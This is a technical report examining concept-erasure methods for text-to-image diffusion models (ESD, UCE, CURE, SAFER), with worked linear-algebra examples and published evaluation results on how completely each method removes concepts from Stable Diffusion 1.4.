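# Can an erased concept be located in a diffusion model's weights?

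## How text steers a diffusion model, and what erasing a concept means

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Concept erasure changes such a model after training so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as a kind of object, an artist's style, a person's face or a type of content, while its other abilities stay intact. Developers want this because the models train on huge collections of web images that include copyrighted work, private individuals and explicit material.

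Retraining on cleaner data takes a lot of computation and doesn't fully work. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered its training images, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran it on 4,703 test prompts and still counted 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for version 1.4. A filter that checks finished images takes little computation, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. Editing the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) avoids both problems in principle, but it raises the question of whether anyone can tell from the edited weights what has been removed, or whether anything has.

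Much of the evidence comes from one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes. But researchers still use version 1.4, and *HyperErase* (September 2026) tests its erasure method on it. The text and image parts of version 1.4 are separate, which makes it a good model for studying how a word affects the image.

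### From prompt to picture

A tokeniser first uses a dictionary to split a prompt such as "a photo of a church" into tokens (words or pieces of words). It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook that runs version 1.4 one component at a time, shows that each token is an index into a table of 49,408 rows of 768 numbers. The row for "church" is its token embedding, which is the same in every prompt. The model adds this embedding to a vector for the token's position, taken from a second table with one vector for each of the 77 positions.

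The sums then pass through the text encoder, a transformer of about 123 million parameters called CLIP ViT-L/14. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, lists the encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning its weights did not change while the image network trained. For each position, the encoder outputs a new vector of 768 numbers, called a text embedding, which depends on the token at that position and the tokens before it. So the text embedding at "church" also reflects "a photo of a", and the embeddings at the end marker and in the padding reflect "church". In the notebook's example, "a picture of a puppy", swapping the token embedding of "puppy" for another word's changes every text embedding from that position on and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

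The picture begins as a block of random numbers of size 4 × 64 × 64, called a latent. It is a compressed image, with 48 times fewer numbers than the 512 × 512 colour picture it will become. A large network called the U-Net, with about 860 million parameters by the count in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), estimates how much of the latent is noise. Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, defined as

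$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi,\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

$\varphi$ is the image features at that layer, $c$ the text embeddings and $d$ a scaling constant. Every location in the image yields a query, and every text position yields a key and a value. The layer compares each query with all 77 keys, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and outputs the values mixed in those proportions. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture "church" has an effect, and the values determine what it contributes there. Version 1.4 has 16 such layers, so it has 32 key and value matrices in total. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) targets these matrices for editing.

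Those matrices are also attractive to edit because the keys and values they produce depend on neither the denoising step nor the image, so one edit applies at every step and to every image, as Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025) point out in *CURE*. A layer's output vector, called its activation, depends on both. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) is based on this difference between the text embedding, which is the input, and the activation, which the network computes from it at a particular step for a particular image.

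At each step the U-Net estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's text embeddings and once with those of an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance subtracts the empty-prompt estimate from the prompt estimate, multiplies the difference by a guidance scale (7.5 in the notebook's first example), and adds the result to the empty-prompt estimate. This pushes the image towards the prompt. A scheduler then removes part of the estimated noise. After 30 to 50 steps, a decoder expands the latent into a photo of a church.

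### Three things called an embedding

The word "embedding" is confusing in this literature because it can also refer to a third object, besides the two above. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, a technique for getting a model to draw one particular thing, such as a user's own toy, from three to five photographs. The technique freezes the whole model, puts an invented word into the prompt, and adjusts only the vector for that word until the model reproduces the photographs. The result is a fitted embedding. It takes the place of a token embedding and passes through the text encoder like one, but it is not in the vocabulary table.

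| Object | Where it comes from | After a cross-attention edit |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One row of the vocabulary table | Identical |
| Text embedding | Text encoder's output for a position in a whole prompt | Identical |
| Fitted embedding | Optimisation against one particular model | A new fit may give a different vector |

Editing the cross-attention matrices does not change the text encoder, so the text embedding of "church" is identical before and after the edit. The edit only has an effect once a key or value matrix multiplies the embedding, so comparing the two models' text embeddings would not reveal it. A fitted embedding, however, can reflect the edit, because the edited matrices take part in the optimisation.

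The papers don't always use these terms this way. Das Biswas and colleagues say they decompose "token embeddings", but the vectors they decompose are outputs of the frozen text encoder, which this report calls text embeddings.

### Subspaces, projection and the singular value decomposition

A text embedding is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and saying that a concept lies in a subspace is a claim about the geometry of that space. A three-dimensional example is enough to show what the claim means.

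Suppose two prompts about churches have the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the matrix with these embeddings as its columns gives perpendicular directions in order of strength, measured by their singular values. The strongest, $u_1=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, has a singular value of 3 and is the direction the two prompts share. The other, $u_2=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, has a singular value of 1 and is the direction in which they differ. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the columns, 9 + 1 = 10, so $u_1$ accounts for nine tenths of it.

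A subspace is everything one can reach by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. With $u_1$ alone that is a line; with $u_1$ and $u_2$ it is a plane. Projecting a vector onto the line keeps only the part that lies along it, and a matrix does the job:

$$P=u_1u_1^T=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now take another church prompt, at (3, 1, 2). Its projection onto the subspace is (2, 2, 0), and removing the subspace means subtracting that projection, which leaves (1, −1, 2). Removing the whole plane instead would leave (0, 0, 2). We can't tell from the geometry whether the model would still draw a church from what is left, so we have to generate images to find out.

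Removing a direction also damages other concepts, and the damage is greater the more they overlap with it. Removing $u_1$ moves a prompt about barns only slightly, from (1, 0, 4) to (0.5, −0.5, 4), but it moves a prompt about castles from (2, 2, 1) to (0, 0, 1), which erases nearly all of it. Removing more directions erases more of the concept and more of its neighbours, a trade-off that recurs throughout work on concept erasure.

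SVD also works on weight matrices, where it pairs each input direction with an output direction. The matrix maps the input direction $v_1$ to the output direction $u_1$, scaled by the corresponding singular value. For a key matrix, the input directions are in the space of text embeddings and the output directions are in the space of keys.

### Erasing by training and erasing by formula

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for much of what came later. The earlier one, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is the work of Gandikota and colleagues and fine-tunes the U-Net, using a frozen copy of the original model as teacher. Write $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ for the frozen copy's noise estimate, $\epsilon_\theta$ for the edited model's, $x_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$ and $c$ for the concept. Training moves the left side towards the right:

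$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is what the word "church" contributes to the noise estimate. Guidance adds it during normal generation, and ESD subtracts it with a strength $\eta$. The loss is the squared gap between the two sides, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full. Training requires no collected pictures of churches, since the model generates its own training latents from the word.

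ESD has two versions that change different weights, which matters to anyone who later inspects them. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. The researchers made both versions because they observed that cross-attention contributes to the picture of a car when the prompt contains the word "car", whereas self-attention (in which image locations attend to one another) contributes whether or not the word appears. When they erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it for prompts with his name and barely changed other artists' styles, while ESD-u removed some features of his style from many artists' work. They used ESD-u to erase whole object classes.

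Training drops out altogether in Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the closed-form method that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced. For each key and value matrix it looks for a new $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in F}\big\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in R}\big\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2$$

$F$ is the forget set, the text embeddings of the concepts to erase, and $R$ is the retain set, the embeddings of the concepts to keep. Each $c_i^*$ is the embedding of a replacement concept. To erase an artist, for example, the new matrix should map the artist's name to the old matrix's output for "art" and leave the outputs for retained prompts unchanged. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so one formula gives the new weights, and the weight change depends only on the old matrix and the listed embeddings.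 The edit takes under a minute. Stable Diffusion still receives the text embedding of the artist's name, and its other layers are unchanged, but the 32 matrices now map that embedding to a different output.

ESD and UCE are no longer considered state of the art, but they are still the usual baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), for example, compares against UCE because UCE needs no retraining and isn't tied to one architecture. Among later methods, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one GPU. *FlowErase-RL* replaces ESD's type of loss with reward optimisation and applies it to flow-matching models, a newer class of generators.

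### How researchers measure success

The basic test counts how often the target still appears. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (ESD) tests object erasure by generating 500 images per class from prompts such as "an image of a church" and classifying them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE) repeats the test on the same ten classes, erasing one class at a time.

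| | Church images recognised as churches | Erased class, average of ten | Classes not erased, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 54.2% | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 8.4% | 2.6% | 79.8% |

ESD-u did far worse on church than on any other class. In some outputs the crosses were gone but the building remained, so a method may remove a symbol of the concept and leave the rest. The original model drew a recognisable cassette player only 15.6% of the time, so an edited model's 0% on that class is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems.

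The count also depends on the prompts. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used about 10,000 prompts per concept and found UCE nearly perfect on celebrities (the face appeared in 0.1% of images) but much weaker on artists' styles (36.3%, down from 63.8%). Its style detector was right only about 82% of the time in a separate check, so small differences between methods mean little. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) also tested prompts that describe a concept without naming it. Models with "dog" erased still drew dogs when the prompt described a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Most of the five methods tested did noticeably worse on such descriptions than on the name itself.

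Erasing a concept should also leave other concepts intact. Random concepts, as in the last column of the table, are an easy test of this, and closely related ones are a hard test. Moon and colleagues prompted for bananas after an edit to remove Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character. The original model produced bananas in 8 images out of 10, the UCE model in 6 and the ESD model in 2. Ten images is a tiny sample, but if concepts have overlapping directions, we would expect removing Pikachu to affect other yellow things too.

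To test general image quality, researchers prompt the model with captions of everyday scenes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. The CLIP score rates how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which is typical of current practice, uses 100 images of the erased concept and compares the edited model with the original on 5,000 caption prompts.

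A high erasure rate can be misleading on its own, because a model that has stopped following prompts will also fail to draw the target. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a rival method, SAeUron, reaches a 100% erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 while the mean CLIP score falls from 25.75 to 14.07. UCE also damages the model when it erases enough artists. With 100 erased, its FID stayed near the original model's (15.09 against 14.49), but with 500 it rose to 72.40.

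### Three questions to keep apart

All these scores are based on images, not on the model's internals. Claims about what happened inside the model come in three kinds, which are easy to confuse.

**Is the edit readable?** Could someone who has the original and edited weights, but doesn't know the target, work out that it was "church"? This may be possible with UCE, because it computes the edit from a formula with few inputs. It seems less likely with ESD-u, because that method makes a thousand small training steps in layers that take no text input.

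**Does the concept lie within a subspace?** This question is about the original model, before any editing. Das Biswas and colleagues call their method interpretable because it builds its directions by SVD from the embeddings of forget and retain prompts. The construction is easy to follow, but it doesn't establish that those few directions hold everything the model can use to draw a church, since a different list of prompts would give different directions.

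Wei and colleagues ask whether erasure removes a concept from the model's representation or only hides it at the surface. Neither formula above guarantees removal. ESD's loss constrains the noise estimate only when the prompt names the concept, and UCE's constrains 32 matrices only at a list of chosen embeddings. A prompt that describes the concept without naming it, or an embedding fitted to the concept, falls outside both.

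The answers can differ. A UCE edit that maps "church" to "building" might be fully readable from the weights, but it would leave the self-attention layers unchanged, and those layers contribute to an object's features whether or not the prompt names the object.

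## Removing a subspace of text embeddings

UCE maps the text embeddings of a concept to a replacement such as "art". CURE, which Das Biswas and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses no replacement. It finds the directions in text-embedding space that carry the concept and shrinks them inside the key and value matrices. Its developers call the method interpretable, and CURE is a good case for testing that description because the whole edit consists of a few matrix calculations that anyone can redo by hand.

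### How CURE builds its edit

The user supplies a forget set and, optionally, a retain set. The frozen text encoder turns the prompts in each set into text embeddings, and these become the columns of two matrices, $E_f$ and $E_r$. CURE then takes the SVD of each:

$$E_f=U_f\Sigma_fV_f^T,\qquad E_r=U_r\Sigma_rV_r^T$$

The directions are the columns of $U_f$, and their singular values $\sigma_i$ are in $\Sigma_f$. The simplest edit would project out all of these directions. But different wordings of a concept also differ in incidental ways, and a plain projection would remove an incidental direction as thoroughly as the main one. Das Biswas and colleagues therefore give each direction a weight that depends on its share $r_i$ of the total squared strength, which they call its energy:

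$$r_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad f(r_i)=\frac{\alpha r_i}{(\alpha-1)r_i+1}$$

The user sets the number $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the weight equals the share, and as $\alpha$ grows the weights of all directions approach 1. The experiments use $\alpha=2$, except for unsafe content, where they use $\alpha=5$.

The formula is a variant of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of stabilising equations by damping their weak directions. With matched settings, Tikhonov's weight would be $\alpha r/(\alpha r+1)$, and CURE's is $\alpha r/(\alpha r+1-r)$. The extra $-r$ matters most for strong directions. If one direction holds all the energy, CURE gives it a weight of exactly 1, while Tikhonov's formula would give it two thirds at $\alpha=2$.

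The weights go into diagonal matrices $\Lambda_f$ and $\Lambda_r$, and the rest is multiplication:

$$P_f=U_f\Lambda_fU_f^T,\qquad P_r=U_r\Lambda_rU_r^T,\qquad P_{dis}=P_f-P_fP_r$$

$$W_K^{new}=W_K(I-P_{dis}),\qquad W_V^{new}=W_V(I-P_{dis})$$

Subtracting $P_fP_r$ keeps the edit from removing whatever the forget directions share with the retained concepts. Applying the edited matrix to an embedding $e$ then gives the same result as applying the original matrix to $(I-P_{dis})e$, a version of $e$ with the concept's directions shrunk. The edit multiplies all 32 key and value matrices by the same factor, $I-P_{dis}$. It takes about two seconds and changes 2.23% of the model's weights.

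Most of this method predates CURE. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, used the same weighting formula and the same $P_f(I-P_r)$ to make image classifiers forget a class. They used separate values of $\alpha$ for the forget and retain sets, whereas CURE uses a single $\alpha$ for both, and they had to search for good values for each class. For the cat class on one small classifier, the best values were 3 for forgetting and 100 for retaining.

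### A worked example

The two earlier church prompts, at (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), have singular values 3 and 1, so the direction they share holds 9/10 of the energy and the direction in which they differ holds 1/10.

| Direction | Share $r$ | Weight at $\alpha=2$ | Left at $\alpha=2$ | Weight at $\alpha=5$ | Left at $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the prompts | 0.9 | 0.947 | 5.3% | 0.978 | 2.2% |
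| Difference between them | 0.1 | 0.182 | 81.8% | 0.357 | 64.3% |

With no retain set and $\alpha=2$, the prompt at (2, 1, 0) moves to (0.49, −0.33, 0), about a quarter of its original length. The remaining vector lies almost entirely along the difference direction. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 shortens it only to a fifth of the original length.

A retain set can undo most of an erasure if it contains a prompt close to the erased concept. Suppose the user wants to keep castles, and the castle prompt is at (2, 2, 1). The retain set then has one direction with all the energy, so that direction's weight is 1 and the edit leaves the castle prompt unchanged. But the castle prompt points almost the same way as the direction the church prompts share, so protecting it restores most of that direction. The church prompt at (2, 1, 0) moves only to (1.75, 0.93, 0), which is 89% of its original length. If the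 user instead protects a barn at (1, 0, 4), which is far from the church prompts, the church prompt ends up at (0.55, −0.29, 0), almost as short as with no retain set.

Protection also weakens as the retain list grows. If ten retained directions are equally strong, each has a tenth of the energy and, at $\alpha=2$, a weight of only 0.18. The edit then restores about a fifth of the overlap with each. That may be why Kodge and colleagues needed an $\alpha$ as high as 100 for retaining, which would raise each of the ten weights to 0.92.

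### Why the edit weakens a concept and doesn't delete it

Without a retain set, the fraction of each direction that survives is

$$1-f(r)=\frac{(\alpha-1)r+1-\alpha r}{(\alpha-1)r+1}=\frac{1-r}{(\alpha-1)r+1}$$

This is zero only when $r=1$, which happens only if the forget set has a single direction. Otherwise, some of each direction remains, however large $\alpha$ is. To remove 99% of the difference direction in the example, $\alpha$ would have to be 891.

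It follows that $I-P_{dis}$ isn't a projection, although the paper describes it as an orthogonal one. Applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, but CURE's operator leaves 5.3% of the shared direction after one application and would leave 0.3% after two. A projection also loses information because it sends many embeddings to the same point, whereas CURE's operator can be inverted.

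This remains true with a retain set. When the forget set has more than one direction, every weight in $P_f$ is below 1. Multiplying by $I-P_r$ can't lengthen a vector, so $P_{dis}e$ is shorter than $e$ for any nonzero $e$, and $e-P_{dis}e$ can't be zero. The operator $I-P_{dis}$ therefore sends only the zero vector to zero, and a square matrix with that property has an inverse. The edited key matrix can still produce every key the original could, but from a different input embedding. Experiments are needed to tell whether any ordinary prompt produces that embedding.

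Real forget sets have several directions. Das Biswas and colleagues plot $P_f$ for the two-word concept "cassette player" as a heat map at several values of $\alpha$, and the map changes as $\alpha$ rises. If the forget set had only one direction, the map couldn't change, because that direction's weight would be 1 at every value of $\alpha$.

If a forget set spreads its energy equally over $n$ directions, the formula gives each a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+n-1)$. At $\alpha=2$ that is 67% for two directions, 18% for ten and 4% for fifty. At a fixed $\alpha$, a longer and more varied list of prompts therefore weakens the edit along every direction, even though it ought to describe the concept better.

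### What the experiments found

For objects, Das Biswas and colleagues repeated the ten-class ResNet-50 test that Gandikota and colleagues had used for ESD and UCE, with no retain set. On average, recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 1.3%, while recognition of the other nine classes was 79.6%, against 78.2% before. Church (4.2%) and garbage truck (7.4%) were the hardest to erase, and the other eight classes were all below 1%. RECE, another closed-form method, did slightly better on the erased classes. Its per-class figures average 0.9%, although the paper's summary row gives 0.3%.

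The operator behind these scores can't remove anything completely, even though the scores look like complete removal. A classifier score near zero shows only that what is left of the concept's directions is too weak to produce a recognisable object from the test prompts. The researchers concede that highly adversarial prompts may still cause partial leakage, as one would expect of an edit that only weakens the concept's directions.

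Artistic style was harder to erase. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each of ten artists, erased Van Gogh with CURE, and asked GPT-4o to identify the style of each image. It still recognised Van Gogh 30% of the time, down from 95%, while its accuracy on the other artists barely changed (94% against 95%). After erasure with UCE, it still recognised Van Gogh 95% of the time. These figures are rough because there were so few prompts. When the researchers erased Kelly McKernan, a living illustrator, accuracy on the other artists rose from 83% to 94%, although erasing one artist shouldn't make the others easier to recognise. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) got a result less favourable to CURE in a larger retest, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*. They used 10,000 varied prompts and still found Van Gogh's style in 46% of images, down from 68%.

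The paper also shows some suggestive examples. After an edit to erase "cat", the model didn't draw cats for "feline" either. After an edit to erase John Wayne, it still drew John Lennon, even though the names share a word and Lennon wasn't on a retain list. The researchers picked these images, so they show that the edit can be specific, but not how often it is.

Das Biswas and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists. Once about 50 were erased, images in the styles of other artists began to differ from the original model's images for the same prompt and random seed, though they still matched their prompts about as well. The researchers put the practical limit at 100 artists, beyond which the interference with other artists' styles becomes noticeable.

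The weighting formula suggests that erasure should also suffer. If all the artists go into one forget matrix, its strongest direction will be what their names have in common, and the directions that separate one artist from another will each hold a small share of the energy. An edit at $\alpha=2$ would then strongly suppress artists in general but barely suppress what is specific to each one. The retest fits this prediction. With one artist erased, the CLIP score between the images and prompts naming that artist was 21.2, and with ten erased it was 25.6, about the same as for artists who weren't on the list.

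### What α and the directions tell a person

In their conference slides, the researchers call $\alpha$ "a single, interpretable knob" and say the method supports "auditable deployment". The evidence for these two claims differs.

$\alpha$ works as a control in the way CURE describes. In the paper's ablation, a larger value gave stronger forgetting and more damage to unrelated artists, and a moderate value balanced the two. Someone tuning an edit can therefore predict which way changing $\alpha$ will shift this balance. But $\alpha$ alone gives little information about what a finished edit did. At $\alpha=2$, CURE removes 95% of a direction that holds nine tenths of the energy and 18% of one that holds a tenth. Working out how much of a concept survives in text-embedding space therefore requires all the energy shares as well as $\alpha$.

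The directions are harder to interpret. Each is an unlabeled list of 768 numbers. SVD chooses perpendicular directions in order of strength, which doesn't make them correspond to anything a person would name. In the worked example, the second direction is whatever distinguishes one church prompt from the other, which needn't be "steeple" or "stained glass". If two singular values are equal, SVD doesn't determine a unique pair of directions, since any rotation of the pair within their plane is equally valid.

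The directions also capture words unrelated to the concept, because a text embedding reflects the rest of the prompt too. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives this mixing as one reason its edit slightly disturbs concepts that should, in theory, stay unchanged.

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how much the directions depend on the choice of prompts, using categories of unsafe content and ordinary categories for comparison. For each category, they drew two separate samples of 5, 10 or 20 phrases, built a subspace from each sample, and measured the angles between the two subspaces. With small samples the angles were large, so two equally reasonable lists of phrases gave noticeably different subspaces. The angles shrank as the samples grew. Ordinary categories followed the same pattern, so there is no reason to expect "church" or "Van Gogh" to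 behave differently. A CURE edit built from an object's name alone uses a very small sample.

In their published CURE experiments, Das Biswas and colleagues didn't test whether a person or a program could identify the erased concept from the singular directions or the edited weights. The heat map of $P_f$ for "cassette player" shows the operator getting broader as $\alpha$ rises, but nothing in it identifies the concept as a cassette player. The method is interpretable in the sense that a person who knows the forget set and $\alpha$ can follow every step and recompute the result. An auditor would usually have the weights but not the forget set, and the paper offers no evidence that the erased concept could be identified in that case.

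### Whose view of the concept is it?

A more basic limit on what these directions can reveal is that CURE computes $P_{dis}$ entirely from the output of the frozen text encoder. The image network is not involved until the last step, when the operator multiplies the network's weights.

The church subspace that CURE finds describes how CLIP's text encoder arranges prompts about churches. CURE would find the same subspace, with the same singular values, if the U-Net's weights were random or if ESD had already erased churches from the model. The subspace therefore can't be evidence about what the U-Net has learned, or about whether it still encodes the concept.

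The energy shares have the same limitation. They measure how strong a direction is among the embeddings, but its effect on the picture also depends on how much the key and value matrices stretch it. Suppose that a concept has two directions with energy shares of 0.99 and 0.01, and that a key matrix stretches the weaker direction ten times as much as the stronger one. The two then contribute about equally to the key. At $\alpha=2$, CURE removes 99.5% of the stronger direction and only 2% of the weaker one, so about half of the concept's contribution to the key remains. Nobody has shown that real concepts have this structure, but CURE's calculation would not detect it if they did.

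The same formulas had less of this problem in *Deep Unlearning*. Kodge and colleagues applied SVD to the activations at each layer of the classifier being edited, so beyond the first layer the directions reflected what that network had computed for the class to be forgotten. Das Biswas and colleagues applied the formulas to cross-attention, where the inputs to the key and value matrices are text embeddings, which come from a different network. In 2026, Moon and colleagues tested subspaces built from the U-Net's own activations instead, and could recognise a concept in new prompts about five times as often as with subspaces built from text embeddings.

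Removing the subspace for "cat" presumably also erases its synonym "feline", because CLIP gives the two words similar embeddings. But a prompt can evoke a concept in the picture even if its embedding isn't close to that of the concept's name. For example, the title "Starry Night" doesn't contain "Van Gogh", but the painting is unmistakably his.

### Widening the subspace beyond the name

That example is the starting point for SAFER, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, designed to erase more than a name. They first asked whether a concept subspace exists at all. In their model, the text embedding of a prompt that mentions the concept is a sum of parts:

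$$e_i=a_iv+o_i+\kappa_i$$

Here $v$ is a component common to all the prompts, $a_i$ is its strength in prompt $i$, $o_i$ comes from the object the prompt describes, and $\kappa_i$ is everything else. They argue that the embeddings lie approximately along $v$ because the object parts are independent and cancel out, but independence alone doesn't justify this. The object parts of different prompts are uncorrelated on average, but each one still adds to the total variance, so $v$ dominates only if it is stronger than the object parts.

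In practice, a single direction seems to capture most of a concept. For Monet's style and for airplanes, the first direction explained far more of the variance than the second. Part of that gap may come from the wording, since prompts like "A painting of ... inspired by the style of ..." share more than the artist's name. A test that removed one direction at a time for Van Gogh is more convincing. Removing the first direction took the style out of the generated pictures and left the objects in place, while removing any of the others left some of the style.

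An ablation in the same paper shows that this may prove little. Removing a subspace built from prompts that name Claude Monet suppressed his style when the prompt named him, but the style came back for indirect references such as "impression sunrise". The subspace had captured what the *name* adds to an embedding, and the model could produce the style without it.

SAFER addresses this by starting from images. Chen and colleagues use textual inversion to fit an embedding to a reference painting, put the fitted word into a list of prompts, run these through the text encoder, and take the first singular direction of the results. They then remove that direction completely with the projection $I-uu^T$. Since one painting can't represent an artist's whole career, they repeat this with more paintings and multiply the projections together. In the Monet ablation, which they judged only by eye, removing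 the direction fitted to *Water Lilies* still left traces of the style for "impression sunrise", while removing the directions from the other paintings as well left no visible traces.

This partly includes the image network, because the fitted embedding is whatever vector makes that network reproduce the painting. But each painting yields only one such vector, and others may work as well. The directions SAFER removes are also still directions in the text encoder's output.

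Two details of the widening work against its purpose. First, SAFER adds a new painting only if an image model rates it as similar enough to the first. This keeps out irrelevant pictures, but it also keeps out the paintings least like the first one, which are the reason for widening. Second, a product of two projections removes a whole plane only if the two directions are perpendicular. If they are 60 degrees apart, the product deletes one direction in the plane and leaves up to half the length of a vector along another. The second projection adds less as the two directions get closer.

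Even so, the method also affects synonyms of the erased name. Chen and colleagues erased each of the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, then generated 200 images from the class name and 200 from three synonyms, such as "jet" and "aircraft" for airplane. They used CLIP to classify the images.

| | Erased class, by name | Erased class, by synonyms | Other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
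| Original model | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| SAFER | 8.2% | 8.0% | 91.1% |

Unlike UCE, SAFER erased synonyms as well as it erased names, but its scores on the classes it was supposed to keep dropped by more than seven points. When cats were the target, the other classes fell to 86.4%. MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with small trained add-ons, came close to SAFER on both names (8.5%) and synonyms (10.5%) and kept the other classes at 97.4%, so handling synonyms doesn't require that loss.

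The side effects were larger for styles. Chen and colleagues scored how closely generated images resembled real paintings by each artist. Erasing Van Gogh cut his score from 0.89 to 0.30, but the average score of the other styles also fell, from 0.68 to 0.48. Chen and colleagues describe the disruption to other styles as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. Erasing Monet affected the other styles less (0.72 to 0.68), but his own score also fell less, from 0.69 to 0.40.

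The geometry would lead us to expect this kind of loss. Park and colleagues tested for it directly by projecting subspaces of different sizes, built from unsafe terms, out of text embeddings. Harmless concepts close to the unsafe ones, such as combat sports and medical emergencies, lost more of their nearest neighbours in embedding space than unrelated concepts did. Removing larger subspaces did more damage and eventually affected the unrelated concepts too. The same pattern appeared with other text encoders, including T5, so it isn't specific to the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

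*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes PARSE, a later method that tries to limit the damage from widening the erased subspace. PARSE also uses textual inversion to look for ways of evoking the concept that its vocabulary missed, but it adds a direction to the subspace only if doing so doesn't harm the retained concepts. It also keeps the erased directions perpendicular to the retained ones. If a concept and its neighbour share a direction, PARSE doesn't erase it, so that part of the concept stays in the model.

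## What different edits leave in the weights

Anyone who has both the original and the edited model can subtract their weights to get the weight change, ΔW, without knowing the erased concept or the editing method. Interpreting ΔW is harder because it contains hundreds of thousands of numbers for a single key or value matrix. How much structure those numbers have depends on how the edit works.

### Deriving UCE's change

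UCE minimises a sum of squared errors, so we can work out its weight change exactly. Write $W$ for the original matrix, $W+\Delta W$ for the edited one, and $v_i^*=Wc_i^*$ for the original matrix's output for the replacement concept. The objective becomes

$$\sum_{c_i\in F}\big\|\Delta W c_i-(v_i^*-Wc_i)\big\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in R}\big\|\Delta W c_j\big\|^2$$

For an erased embedding, ΔW should supply the difference between the replacement's output and the current one. For a kept embedding, it should supply nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

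$$\Delta W=\sum_{c_i\in F}(v_i^*-Wc_i)\,c_i^TA^{-1},\qquad A=\sum_{c_i\in F}c_ic_i^T+\sum_{c_j\in R}c_jc_j^T$$

Gandikota and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix by assuming that the retain set contains most of the concepts the model knows. The assumption isn't necessary, because the target for a kept embedding is defined as the old matrix's output for that embedding.

The matrix $A$ is invertible only if the embeddings in it span all 768 dimensions, which a short list can't do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add the 768 coordinate axes to the retain set, as if each were a concept. This makes $A$ invertible, but it also penalises change in every direction, so an erased embedding moves only part of the way to its replacement.

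Each term in the formula for ΔW multiplies a column by a row, which gives a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank of ΔW is therefore at most the number of erased embeddings. If the forget set contains only one embedding, for "church", the change to each weight is the product of one number from the column and one from the row. The bound is useless for long lists, such as the 1,000 artists that Gandikota and colleagues erased, because a matrix with 768 columns can't have a rank above 768 anyway.

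The row for each erased concept is $c_i^TA^{-1}$, the concept's embedding multiplied by $A^{-1}$. For the ten object classes, Gandikota and colleagues preserved only the coordinate axes, so $A^{-1}$ only shortens the embedding, and the row for "church" points in the same direction as the text embedding of "church". When they erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to bring interference with other artists close to zero. With that many preserved embeddings in $A$, its inverse shrinks the components that the erased artist's embedding shares with them, so the row mostly reflects what sets the artist apart.

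In the three-dimensional example, the edit erases the church prompt at (2, 1, 0), keeps the castle prompt at (2, 2, 1), and gives the coordinate axes a weight of 1. The row is then (4, −1, −3)/12. It has turned 52 degrees away from the church prompt and is 79 degrees from the castle prompt, although the two prompts are only 27 degrees apart.

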